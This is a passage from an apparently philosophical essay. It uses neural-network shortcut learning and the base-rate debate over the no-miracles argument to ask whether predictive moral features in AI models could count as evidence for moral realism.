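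The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule's total cost in bits is

cost = L + N × D,

where L is the length of the rule itself, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose that a colour rule has an L of 100 and a D of 0.5, while a shape rule has an L of 2,100 and a D of 0.1. The colour rule is cheaper below 5,000 examples and the shape rule is cheaper above that.

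Marty and colleagues tested this on networks that sorted handwritten digits into those below and above five. The images also had a colour and a small watermark that helped predict the answer. In one version, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the digit's shape when they had more. In another, the watermarks were more predictive than shape but came in many patterns that a network had to memorise. Networks used shape at first and switched to the watermarks as the data grew. Across settings, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

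Collecting more data can therefore remove one shortcut and later introduce another. However, the experiment used cues that were easy to separate, and in real photographs a network may combine several partly predictive cues. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but even in the experiment the networks shifted gradually.

The design of a network can also change which cue it relies on. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. Networks with a standard activation function, the function that each unit applies to its input, were prone to shortcuts. Replacing it with specially learned functions could make the networks favour either half of the image. This is compatible with the proof by Hermann and colleagues, who call the bias inevitable in nonlinear networks but prove it for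 only one standard activation function.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the availability of cues, which makes it hard to predict the failure rate for a new task from it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is hard to define mathematically, and uses the length of a pattern of bits as a stand-in. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure for realistic datasets, based on how closely a label matches the patterns that a network learns fastest. Nobody seems to have applied such a measure to moral judgments. Unpleasant words are probably easier to extract from a story than the fact that someone did not consent, so moral features could well fail more often than features for hummingbirds do.

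### Two separate rates

The evidence supports different conclusions about how often predictive features miss their named property and how often they track no real property at all.

Features miss the named property often enough to matter. The best figure for photographs is 12.6%, which is probably too low because core features do not always track their class, though the network's adversarial training may have raised it. There is no comparable figure for text, only evidence that networks use many of the strong surface cues researchers have thought to test. The probability that an unchecked feature misses could be anywhere from a few percent to more than half, depending on the task and the kind of feature.

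Nobody has measured how often features track no real property, and the methods behind the counts in the table could not have identified a processing artifact. The only serious candidates for such artifacts are faint pixel patterns that help to classify new photographs. Ordinary image classifiers use these patterns heavily, so the rate for these classifiers could be substantial if the patterns are artifacts, or close to zero if they are real details of fur or tissue that people cannot see. The rate cannot be higher than the rate at which features miss the property they are named for, because a feature that tracks nothing real also misses that property.

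## Base rates in the argument from success to truth

A failure rate describes only features that have already proved predictive. Inferring from a feature's success that it tracks the property it is named for also requires the prior rate, which is the share of all candidate features that do so. Philosophers of science have debated the same problem about scientific theories for more than twenty years.

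### The charge of ignoring the base rate

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific realism were false. Colin Howson, in a book published in 2000, restated this no-miracles argument in terms of probabilities. Let T mean that a theory is approximately true and S that it makes successful predictions, and let P(S | T) be the probability of S if T is true. The argument is then:

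1. P(S | T) is high, because true theories usually succeed.
2. P(S | not T) is low, because false theories rarely do.
3. So P(T | S) is high, and a successful theory is probably true.

Howson objected that the conclusion does not follow. By Bayes' theorem,

P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × P(not T)].

The probability that a successful theory is true equals the share of all theories that are both true and successful, divided by the share that are successful. It therefore depends on P(T), the share of all theories that are true. Neither premise includes P(T), and ignoring it is the base rate fallacy.

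Magnus and Callender, who make the same charge, illustrate it with a medical test. The test detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 people in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Devitt (2019) reports in *The “No-Miracles Argument” Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy* that most staff and students at Harvard Medical School answered 95% when asked such a question.

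The test is still informative, since a positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to 2%. But realists want to say that a successful theory is probably true, and a twentyfold increase is not enough for that if true theories are rare. Magnus and Callender think realists can't solve this problem. If realists had an independent way to find out how many theories are true, they wouldn't need the no-miracles argument, and without one they can only assume what their opponents deny.

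Arguments about particular things can escape this problem. When physicists searched for the W particle, they had to know how often other events would look like one, and they could work this out from theories of those events that they had tested separately. Some learned features can also be checked separately. For example, people can test whether a unit named "hummingbird" responds to hummingbirds.

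### Can realists ignore the base rate?

Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the charge assumes someone picked the theory at random. Doctors usually test people who have symptoms. If half of the people with certain symptoms have the disease, a positive result on the same test means a 95% chance of having it. Scientists likewise choose which theories to test, and may tend to choose true ones.

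Henderson takes the success of science as a whole as evidence that scientists are better than chance at choosing true theories. But Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, agrees with earlier critics that this does not put a lower limit on the base rate. Even if scientists were a hundred times better than chance, most of the theories they chose could be false.

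Devitt restricts the argument to well-established theories, which scientists have tested thoroughly and generally accept. A theory that made bad predictions would never become well established, so all of these theories are successful, including any false ones. The only relevant base rate is therefore the share of well-established theories that are true, which is what the argument tries to estimate. Devitt compares this to claiming that most chefs at three-Michelin-star restaurants trained at certain schools. We don't need to know how many chefs in general trained there to assess that claim.

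Magnus and Callender had considered a similar restriction and called it selection bias. Devitt seems right that there is no bias if the conclusion is only about the selected theories. But if every theory in the group is successful, success cannot help separate the true ones from the false ones. We also have no way to look up which theories are true, as we could look up where a chef trained. Devitt accepts that the argument needs more support and thinks it is weak for other reasons.

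*The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) defends the argument more simply, by claiming that people commit the fallacy only if they have access to the base rate. This may clear realists of a mistake in reasoning, but it gives them no more reason to believe their conclusion.

Stathis Psillos argued that realists can sometimes ignore the base rate even when it is low. He used a well-known example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness to an accident says that the cab was blue. The witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time, so the probability that the cab was blue is only 41%. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, answers three arguments that Psillos drew from this case:

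- **Caution.** A witness who knows that most cabs are green may say "blue" only when quite sure, and scientists may be just as careful about calling a theory true. Dyck replies that even if only 1% of false theories passed, a successful theory would have just a 9% chance of being true if one theory in 1,000 is.
- **Explanation.** Truth explains a theory's success and falsity does not, so Psillos thought the rarity of true theories was irrelevant. But having a disease also explains a positive test better than being healthy does, and doctors who ignored how rare the disease was would misdiagnose most of the people who tested positive.
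- **Fairness.** If courts decided such cases by probability alone, the green company would pay for every accident of this kind, although it caused only 59% of them. Dyck points out that if they simply trusted the witness, the blue company would pay every time, which is no fairer. It is also hard to see how anyone could be unfair to a theory.

Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, also rejected an attempt to save the argument and concluded that there was no realistic hope for it.

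Some realists avoid probabilities and say that truth is the best explanation of success. Dyck thinks this makes it harder for them to answer the pessimistic induction, which cites past theories that succeeded but were false. Realists can reply that true theories used to be rare, so most successful theories were false even though each false theory was unlikely to succeed. But realists who rule out luck as an explanation for the success of current theories can hardly use this reply, because it attributes the success of past false theories to luck.

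### Estimating the base rate from successes

In 2018 Dawid and Hartmann proposed a way to estimate the base rate. They count how many of the theories tested in a field were successful. If false theories rarely succeed, a field with many successes must contain some true theories. The overall success rate, P(S), gives the base rate:

P(T) = [P(S) − P(S | not T)] / [P(S | T) − P(S | not T)].

Suppose 90% of true theories, 10% of false theories and 30% of all theories succeed. The base rate of true theories is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. Of 1,000 theories, 250 are true and 225 of those succeed, while 750 are false and 75 of those succeed. A successful theory therefore has a 75% chance of being true (225 out of 300), even though most theories are false and most fail.

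The estimate has to include all the theories that scientists tested. As Dyck points out, we learn little from the success of our best theories, because we count them among our best only if they have succeeded. Scientists also discard obviously bad ideas before testing, so the false theories that remain will succeed more often than false theories in general. The 10% figure may therefore be too low for the theories that scientists test.

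Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, doubts that we can learn anything about a new theory from the success of others. In Boge's example, as Nyström describes it, several weather forecasters in ancient Greece have been fairly successful, and Boge asks why we would expect the same of a newcomer about whom we know nothing else. Nyström answers that when we know only which group someone belongs to, the group's record is our best guide. If we know of a relevant difference, such as a worse method, we should use that too, but a critic has to say what the difference is.

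Boge also points to fields with many incompatible theories. Models of the atomic nucleus, for example, can make good predictions from contradictory assumptions. If a field's theories fall into ten groups that contradict one another, at most one group can contain true theories. Boge concludes that the base rate can be no higher than 10%, yet Dawid and Hartmann's formula may give 25%. Nyström agrees that the two figures can conflict, but says the mistake is probably the assumption that false theories rarely succeed.

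This response seems right, but it defends only the logic of the argument. Nyström, Dawid and Hartmann all accept that realists must still show that false theories rarely succeed.

### A no-miracles argument for AI

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel applied this version of the argument to AI in 2024 and gave the example with a base rate of 0.25. They replace "the theory is approximately true" with "the system accurately represents its target". If accurate systems usually predict well and inaccurate ones rarely do, a system that predicts well is probably accurate, provided that enough systems in the field are successful.

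A neural network differs from a theory in several ways that might block the argument. It contains no sentences that could be true, but Rowbottom and colleagues note that a map can be accurate without being a sentence. Some philosophers also say that nothing represents anything unless someone intends it to. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that leading theories of the mind explain how brains represent things without anyone intending them to, and that the same could apply to networks.

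It may also be impossible to find anything like a theory inside a network. But scientists do not predict from theories alone either. Urbain Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position using Newton's law of gravitation, observations, approximations and a rule about the spacing of planets that is not even roughly true. Rowbottom and colleagues therefore judge the combined accuracy of everything used to make a prediction.

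Rowbottom and colleagues' main case is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a competition that compared predictions with measured structures, its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a typical atom, while the next best system's was 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold2 produces an early prediction of the structure and then refines it. Rowbottom and colleagues think it would be unlikely to do so well if it systematically misrepresented proteins, for example by violating the rules of geometry. They do not claim to know how it represents them.

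Rowbottom and colleagues argue that training explains how AlphaFold2 came to predict well, but not what makes it predict well now. This is their reply to the suggestion that it predicts well simply because its developers trained it to. Similarly, the qualifying rounds at Wimbledon explain why the finalists are excellent players, but not what makes a particular finalist excellent.

They claim only that their argument for AI is as good as the original argument for scientific theories, and they admit that if theirs is clearly bad, the original may be bad too. The pneumonia network did well partly by recognising hospitals, which might suggest that the AI argument is bad. A realist can reply that the network was never successful in the same sense as an established theory, because scientists usually test such a theory in many different settings, and the network did much worse on X-rays from Indiana.

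In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) defend the weaker conclusion that success supports the existence of "quasi-representations". These have everything a representation needs, except that they need not be about anything. Their example is GraphCast, a weather-forecasting system. The weaker claim is easier to defend but less useful for naming features, because a name like "pneumonia" specifies what a feature is about.

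Even this version has critics. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) argues that success on new inputs is not evidence that a model has captured its target, because the way developers select models already explains the success, and because models are so opaque that we cannot easily separate what they have captured about the target from everything else they have picked up. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares machine learning models in science to highly simplified "toy" models, which can be useful without closely resembling what they model.

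Success is evidence of accuracy whenever accurate models are more likely to succeed than inaccurate ones, so the claim that success is no evidence at all seems too strong. But if inaccurate models succeed almost as often, success is very weak evidence.

### What shortcuts do to the argument

Shortcuts make it much more likely that an inaccurate model will succeed, because a cue that worked in training will usually work in an ordinary held-out test. Training strengthens whatever helps predict the label, so the features that remain afterward are much more likely to pass such a test than features chosen at random. Dyck's point about false theories therefore applies to networks too.

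The table uses made-up numbers to show the size of the effect. Let T now mean that a feature tracks its named property and S that it passes a test, and suppose that 25% of all candidate features track theirs. The first row uses the pass rates from Rowbottom and colleagues' example. The other two use pass rates chosen to illustrate an ordinary test and a test under distribution shift.

| Test | Tracking features that pass | Non-tracking features that pass | Chance that a passing feature tracks |
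|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 10% | 75% |
| Ordinary held-out test | 90% | 80% | 27% |
| Test under distribution shift | 80% | 10% | 73% |

Out of every 1,000 features, 225 that track their named property and 600 that don't would pass the ordinary test, so passing would raise the chance that a feature tracks its property only from 25% to 27%. With the shifted test, 200 tracking features and 75 non-tracking ones would pass, so passing would raise that chance to about 73%. The shifted test would reject 25 more tracking features than the ordinary one, perhaps because the new images were less clear.

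Multiplying the odds before a test by the ratio between the two pass rates, called the likelihood ratio, gives the odds after a pass. This ratio is 9 in the original example, about 1.1 for the ordinary test and 8 for the shifted one. A 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3, so passing the shifted test raises the odds to 8 to 3, or a 73% chance.

Shortcuts also undermine Dawid and Hartmann's way of estimating the base rate. In the illustration, 82.5% of features pass the ordinary test. Someone who saw this high rate but assumed that only 10% of non-tracking features pass would estimate a base rate of 91% and conclude that 99% of passing features track their named property. The true figure is 27%, because most of the passes come from shortcuts.

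Knowing the correct pass rates would help only a little. The formula divides by the difference between them, which is 10 percentage points for the ordinary test, so any error in the overall success rate becomes ten times as large in the estimated prior rate. The estimate would be 5% if 80.5% of the features in a sample passed, and 45% if 84.5% passed.

The 10% figure for the shifted test assumes that the shift breaks the link between the misleading cue and the label. Moving to a new hospital would do this for a feature that responds to the old hospital's scanner. For the chest-tube detector, a test at a new hospital would be hardly better than an ordinary test. To design a good shifted test, researchers need some idea of which cues a network might be using.

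### Carrying a rate to a new domain

The census of ImageNet features estimates the failure rate, P(not T | S), directly, because it covered only units that already contributed strongly to a classifier's answers. The estimate therefore doesn't require Bayes' theorem or knowledge of how common tracking is among all the network's units. Devitt's question about the chefs has the same form, and its answer can also be checked.

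We need Bayes' theorem to apply the result to features that nobody can check in this way. We cannot simply reuse the failure rate, because it depends on the prior rate, which may be different in the new domain. Doctors have the same difficulty when they move a test from a hospital ward to the general public. A larger share of the positive results will be wrong, because a smaller proportion of the general public is ill. The test's detection rate and false alarm rate will usually change less.

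For features, the corresponding quantities are the two pass rates, or their ratio. These could apply in a new domain if the test were equally strict there and misleading cues correlated with the labels about as strongly. The prior rate would have to come from the new domain.

The census does not give the pass rates, because it left out the units that contributed little. Suppose, for simplicity, that every unit the crowd workers called core tracks its class, so that the failure rate is 12.6%. A prior rate of 25% with a likelihood ratio of about 21 would produce this failure rate, but so would a prior rate of 80% with a ratio of about 1.7. In a new domain where only 5% of candidate features track their named property, 52% of the features that pass would track it under the first ratio, but only 8% would under the second.

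To find the pass rates, researchers would have to check features that failed the test as well as those that passed. They could do this with photographs, where people can see what a unit responds to, and then compare ordinary tests with shifted ones. They would still need a prior rate for the new domain, and Nyström's defence allows us to borrow one from other cases only while we know of no relevant difference between those cases and the new one. A difference in how people produced the labels would be relevant, because it could affect both how many features track the named property and how many features that don't track it still pass.

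## What the failure rate implies for moral realism

We cannot use the rate for hummingbird features as a prior for moral features, because realists and their opponents disagree about whether the moral rate is above zero. If error theorists are right, nothing is morally wrong, so no feature tracks wrongness, however well it predicts. Anyone who assumes that 25% of candidate features track moral properties has assumed that such properties exist. It is fairer to start by estimating the probability of each possible explanation of a moral feature's success, because this leaves room for doubt about realism.

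### The argument at its strongest

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument from a network's moral features to moral realism, but several people have defended parts of it. In *Dialogue*, a written conversation from 2026, Alfour and davidad discuss whether goodness is a "natural abstraction", meaning roughly a concept that very different minds would arrive at because it fits how the world is organised. davidad, who runs a programme on safe AI at the British funding agency ARIA, thinks it is. He believes that language models grasped this concept between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, "rather than merely mirroring human values". In his view, the most efficient way for a model to become good at strategy is to learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and correct them by finding more coherent explanations.

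Two other claims would strengthen this. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that different networks increasingly represent data in the same way, even when some learn from images and others from text, and that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Could we find evidence for moral realism?*, argues that if very different minds, including AI systems, arrived at the same moral views, this would be some evidence that there are moral truths. Together, these claims give the following argument:

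1. Capable networks come to represent things in similar ways because they are modelling the same reality.
2. Their moral features are part of this. They do more than copy people's opinions, because they correct inconsistencies and apply to unfamiliar cases.
3. Such agreement is more likely if there are moral facts than if there are none.
4. So it is evidence that there are moral facts.

This argument is better than one from prediction alone, since many shortcuts would not appear in a different network or hold up in an unfamiliar case. But each of its premises is open to doubt. *An Ontology of Representations* accepts that networks converge but argues that they converge on the statistics of the world as humans encounter it, a weaker claim than convergence on objective reality. The difference is crucial for moral features, because human opinions are a large part of what language models learn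 from.

The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from personal experience. davidad says that question-and-answer tests do not capture a model's grasp of goodness at all, but that someone who has spent over 1,000 hours with language models can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. He had believed in a natural concept of goodness long before these models existed, lost confidence in it after 2016, and regained it largely by talking to them. Alfour replies that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and that their answers tend to reflect the user's own psychology and vocabulary. He thinks the models have learned how people understand goodness, which is easier than learning what goodness is.

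Correcting inconsistencies would not settle this either. A network could learn the rules of etiquette and detect where people apply them inconsistently, but that would not make etiquette independent of people's attitudes. Coherence may also be a poor guide to moral truth. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an argument by the philosopher Queloz that moral and other normative truths may not form a consistent whole. If they don't, a model cannot infer the missing ones by making the rest consistent.

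### Three explanations of a predictive moral feature

Suppose that a feature predicts which new acts people will call wrong. There are three possible explanations:

- It tracks a moral property that does not depend on anyone's attitudes.
- It tracks people's attitudes, their social norms or the words they use about morality.
- It is a processing artifact.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the feature's success should change our confidence in each explanation. The second column shows how likely each explanation seemed beforehand, and the third shows the probability that the feature would predict well if that explanation were true. The last column is the product of those two numbers divided by the sum of all the products, 0.78.

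| Explanation | Before | Chance of success | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral property | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Attitudes, norms or words | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Processing artifact | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Success makes an artifact much less likely and the other two explanations more likely. But the first of these, that the feature tracks a moral property, remains exactly 0.6 times as likely as the second, because success was equally likely under both. More successes of the same kind would not change this ratio, so even if they ruled out artifacts completely, the probability that the feature tracks a moral property would never rise above 0.375.

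To change the ratio, we would need a result that one explanation predicts better than the other. For example, a test outcome with a probability of 0.8 under the first explanation, 0.2 under the second and 0.1 under the third would raise the probability of the first from 0.35 to 0.69. Such a test is hard to find because it would have to use cases in which people's attitudes don't match the moral facts, and we would need to know the moral facts in those cases.

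The same problem arises when researchers look inside a network. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes to find six directions in language models, one for each category in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. The six directions were distinct but overlapped more than those for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. Their arrangement seemed to reflect the statistics of the training text. It showed no sign of the theory's division between concerns that protect individuals and those that bind groups together, although the test was too small to rule that division out.

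We would expect this result if the directions tracked how people write about morality. But a realist can answer that people write about care and fairness together because the two really are related. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the directions track how people write about morality rather than moral facts.

### Natural properties that might be moral properties

The first two explanations have been treated as rivals so far, but many naturalist realists would say that they could both be true, because people's moral attitudes may themselves respond to a moral property.

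Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and others developed a version of this view, known as Cornell realism, in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it by comparing goodness with health. We cannot see health directly, and healthy people do not all look alike, but we recognise health by its usual causes, such as food and the absence of disease, and its usual effects, such as energy and a long life. According to Boyd, goodness is also a complex natural property with typical causes and effects. Honesty and pleasure contribute to it, and human flourishing and political peace tend to result from it.

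A moral feature may respond to a mixture of cues without being a shortcut. In the case of health, a feature that responded only to rosy cheeks would be a shortcut, because a feverish patient can have them too. A feature that combined many signs, and gave rosy cheeks less weight when the patient had a fever, might track health. A feature for goodness would likewise have to respond to things as different as a kept promise and a nourishing meal.

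Boyd also needs to explain how the word "good" comes to refer to this property when nobody can define it. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, set out his answer, which extends a theory about words like "water":

1. Someone first uses "water" for the liquid that fills rivers and wells, without knowing what it is made of.
2. Other people pick up the word and intend to refer to the same thing.
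3. The word therefore refers to H₂O, because H₂O is at the start of this causal chain, even if no speaker has heard of chemistry.
4. In the same way, a moral word refers to whichever natural property causally regulates people's use of it.

If this is right, a network trained on millions of uses of "wrong" has been learning from the effects of wrongness. Wrongness influences people's judgments, the judgments become labels, and the labels shape the network's feature. People's attitudes then connect wrongness to the network, as a radiologist's report connects pneumonia to a network trained to detect it.

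Peter Railton offers a more specific account of the natural property. He argues that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels terrible and doesn't realise he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so drinking them is good for him whether or not he wants to. For Railton, an act is right if it meets a standard that takes everyone's interests equally into account. He thinks this standard can help explain events, since a society that ignores some people's interests may be more prone to revolution. On this account, a feature that responded to whether a decision ignored someone's interests could be tracking part of what makes the decision wrong.

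Critics object that full information might change people so much, or make them so miserable, that their wishes would no longer show what is good for their ordinary selves. But Railton's account at least gives researchers something to look for, as does David Copp's proposal that being good is the same as promoting social cooperation.

The naturalist's reply changes the probabilities in the illustration. Suppose that in half of the cases covered by the second explanation, attitudes respond to a moral property closely enough for the feature to track it too. The probability that the feature tracks a moral property is then 0.55 before the test and 0.63 after it. Both figures are higher than in the original illustration, but only because of the assumption about attitudes, which the network's success does not support. An error theorist can accept that some natural property regulates our use of "wrong"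 and still deny that this property is wrongness. Richard Joyce, for example, argues that a moral requirement would have to give everyone a reason to comply, and no natural property seems to do that.

A feature that tracks attitudes also may not track what those attitudes respond to. A feature that depends on thermometer readings tracks the temperature only while the thermometers work. If propaganda makes people hate a minority, a feature that depends on public attitudes will change, even though the harm of mistreating that minority stays the same.

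### Harman's challenge

Gilbert Harman challenged moral realism by arguing that our psychology explains our moral beliefs without appealing to moral facts. His challenge looks even stronger when applied to a neural network. We know that people supplied the labels and that training adjusted the network's features to match them, so we can explain the features without mentioning wrongness.

However, a similar explanation of the pneumonia network would mention only radiologists' reports and never pneumonia. We still need pneumonia to explain why the radiologists wrote what they did. Harman's challenge therefore shifts from the network to the people who labelled its examples. The network's success gives neither side a new argument about those people.

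Sturgeon's reply to Harman uses a test, which Oliveira and Perrine describe in detail in *Cornell Realism, Explanation, and Natural Properties*. To find out whether Hitler's depravity helps explain our belief that he was depraved, we ask whether we would still have believed it if he had not been. Sturgeon thinks we would not, because a Hitler who was not depraved would have acted differently. Harman answered in 1986 that realists also have to explain why the belief depends on the moral fact. Sturgeon then argued that moral facts get their causal power from the physical and psychological facts that make them up, just as pain gets its power to stop a runner from activity in the nervous system.

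Cornell realists argue that depravity is worth mentioning, even if the underlying facts cause the behavior, because it lets us make predictions we could not otherwise make. The nervous systems of two runners in pain may never be in exactly the same state, but we can predict from their pain that both will stop. Similarly, knowing that someone is depraved may help us predict how they will behave in a completely new situation.

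Oliveira and Perrine are not convinced that this makes moral properties natural. They argue that moral explanations differ from scientific ones in important ways, and that moral properties lack two features that natural properties typically have.

Sturgeon's test is also too easy for a network's features to pass. A feature that responds only to bodily injury would be active for a story about a stabbing. If the act had not been wrong, perhaps because the attacker had shaken the victim's hand instead, the feature would have been inactive, so it passes the test without tracking wrongness. We can catch this mistake by comparing the stabbing with an operation in which a surgeon makes a similar wound with the patient's consent, since the injury feature would be active for both.

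This comparison separates wrongness from injury but not from disapproval, because people disapprove of stabbings and approve of surgery. Separating wrongness from disapproval requires a case in which most people are mistaken, and slavery is the obvious candidate. *Value learning for moral essentialists*, a forum post, uses this case to suggest that an AI system that had learned the dispositions behind people's moral judgments, instead of a list of their opinions, might have become an abolitionist if sent back to the 1700s.

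Researchers could try something like this by training a model only on texts from a period when most writers accepted slavery. If the model condemned slavery, it would at least be doing more than repeating the majority view. But some writers of the time did condemn slavery, and many others condemned cruelty and theft, so the model could reach the abolitionist answer by applying common attitudes more consistently than most people did. The second explanation could account for that result too.

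### Moral Twin Earth

The best-known objection to Boyd's theory of reference is a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. It adapts one by Hilary Putnam about Twin Earth, a planet whose rivers and lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water". Putnam concluded that their word means something different from ours, so they are right when they say their glasses contain "water".

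On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" to praise, blame and guide their actions, as we do, but a different natural property regulates their use of the words. Suppose that our use of "wrong" depends on an act's consequences and theirs depends on whether it breaks a duty. If Boyd is right, the two words refer to different things. If we say that breaking a certain promise is not wrong and they say it is, both statements could be true, and we would not be disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly the wrong result, because we would take ourselves to be disagreeing with them about what is wrong.

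We can easily build a version of this case by training one network on our verdicts and another on those from Moral Twin Earth. Each will have a feature that predicts local verdicts very well, and if the naturalists are right, each feature may track the property that regulates the local use of "wrong". Predictive success gives us no reason to prefer one feature to the other. In a milder case that has already occurred, networks trained on toxicity ratings from different groups of American raters rated the same comments differently.

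The underlying worry is that Boyd's theory turns into relativism. If "wrong" refers to whatever regulates its use in a community, a reformer who says that everyone in the community misapplies the word seems to be talking nonsense, yet some reformers have made such claims and been right.

Realists have several answers. Some philosophers dispute the thought experiment, and one critic argues that our intuitions about both planets are too unstable to support any conclusion. David Brink changes the theory so that moral words refer to whatever properties people need to justify actions and institutions to one another. Brogaard and Slote object that this makes the answer depend on which beings a culture counts as persons.

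In *'Good' On Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord (1997) accepts that something regulates our use of moral words but denies that science can identify it. He argues that moral words refer to moral kinds, which are groupings that matter from the point of view of the best moral theory. The acts that influence our use of "wrong" and those that influence its use on Twin Earth may have little in common scientifically but still belong to the same moral kind. The two communities would then mean the same thing by "wrong" and could disagree about what is wrong.

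This answers the objection but makes the argument from networks harder to use. If Sayre-McCord is right, researchers could know everything about what a feature responds to and still need a moral theory to decide whether those things form a moral kind. Brogaard and Slote's own theory has a similar consequence. They hold that an act is wrong when it shows a lack of empathy, and that we know this through reflection, not scientific investigation. Researchers could test whether a feature tracks a lack of empathy, but they could conclude from a positive result that it tracks wrongness only if they already accepted the theory.

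### What could play the part of the bird?

Someone who doubts the label "hummingbird" can examine the bird, but it is hard to find anything we could examine to check the label "wrong".

One candidate is practical success. Alfour says that if anyone had discovered the nature of goodness, we would have reliable ways to solve coordination problems, knowledge of how to raise children so that they thrive, and widely accepted answers to old disputes about matters like euthanasia and prison. He compares this with calculus, where whole classes of problems have known solutions. davidad accepts part of the challenge and predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032.

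This is a real test, and a model that passed it would be extremely useful. Passing would show that the model knows how to make people thrive, cooperate or agree. Railton and Copp would count that as moral knowledge, but someone who thinks morality sometimes requires sacrificing those things would not. Agreement could also come from persuasion, and Alfour excludes cases in which people accept an answer only because language models have influenced them all.

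Another candidate is a method's track record on other subjects. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes a proposal to find which AI methods do best on questions with checkable answers and then trust them on philosophical questions. This proposal has the same weakness as applying a pass rate to a new domain, since a method can do well at mathematics and forecasting for reasons that don't apply to ethics. The chosen methods would also give answers about right and wrong even if error theorists are right and there are no moral facts to discover.

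Buckner's two tests for artifacts, intervention and agreement between methods, do not need an independent check of this kind. Agreement seems more promising at first. A comment under *Value learning for moral essentialists* suggests that realists should expect systems to learn the same values whatever their training data, while anti-realists should expect the data to matter a great deal. Researchers could train models on texts from very different moral traditions and see whether their verdicts converge as the models become more capable.

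The data did seem to matter in an earlier study, which found that models in several languages encoded different moral leanings. But those models are from 2022, and a realist could say that they had too little data or biased data. The same comment anticipates this reply, which is reasonable only if realists say in advance which data are biased, because otherwise no result could count against realism.

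If the models did agree, shared bias would be an obvious explanation, since nearly all large models learn from much the same human writing. *Could we find evidence for moral realism?* accepts this possibility and claims only that agreement should make us somewhat more confident in realism. One reader objects that people who can design minds can make them agree on anything. Another comment, which seems better, is that if AI systems became superb philosophers, we should pay more attention to their arguments than to how many of them agreed.

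Agreement might also come from coordination. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* considers very different intelligent beings who cannot communicate but each try to give the same moral verdict as the others. They might succeed by reasoning about the pressures that any successful civilisation has to survive.

davidad's own account of goodness is similar. Vals and davidad, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, discuss his view that ethical ways of living are those that the largest coalition of minds, spread across many possible universes, would choose to support. He describes this as independent of any particular mind. But it still depends on what minds would choose, so it is closer to constructivism than to robust realism. A comment on the conversation calls the theory a promissory note, because it leaves open how to define the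 largest coalition and whether that coalition's choices would be good for humans.

Intervention has a different problem, because researchers cannot change the wrongness in a story and leave everything else the same. Most philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Researchers can add consent to the story, or remove an injury, and see whether a feature changes. This can show that the feature responds to consent, but not that consent matters morally.

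In fairness to naturalists, nobody can change a patient's health without changing something in the body either. We still trust doctors' judgments about health because people largely agree on what health does, such as keeping patients alive and free of pain. Railton tries to identify similar effects of rightness in his claim about revolutions. If societies that treated everyone's interests equally turned out to be more stable, that would support his claim that equal treatment explains events, but not his further claim that equal treatment is rightness.

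davidad compares moral disagreement with disagreement in physics. Physicists do not know how to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, but nobody concludes that there are no laws of physics. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that disagreement alone refutes realism. It does not remove the difference over checks, because physicists mostly agree about which observations would support one theory over another, and moral philosophers have no comparable agreement.

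### Do failures support anti-realism?

The failures in the earlier cases do not support the anti-realist argument that if moral features often turn out to be shortcuts, there are probably no moral properties. Those failures occurred even though hummingbirds, pneumonia and waterbirds all exist.

A failure by a moral feature could count against realism, but how much depends on how often such features would fail if moral properties did exist. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that wrongness exists. If it does not, every feature named "wrong" misses. If it does, a feature misses with probability f. After we discover one miss, the chance that wrongness exists is

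P(wrongness exists | miss) = f / (1 + f).

| Chance of missing a property that exists (f) | Chance that wrongness exists after a miss |
|---|---|
| 12.6% | 11% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

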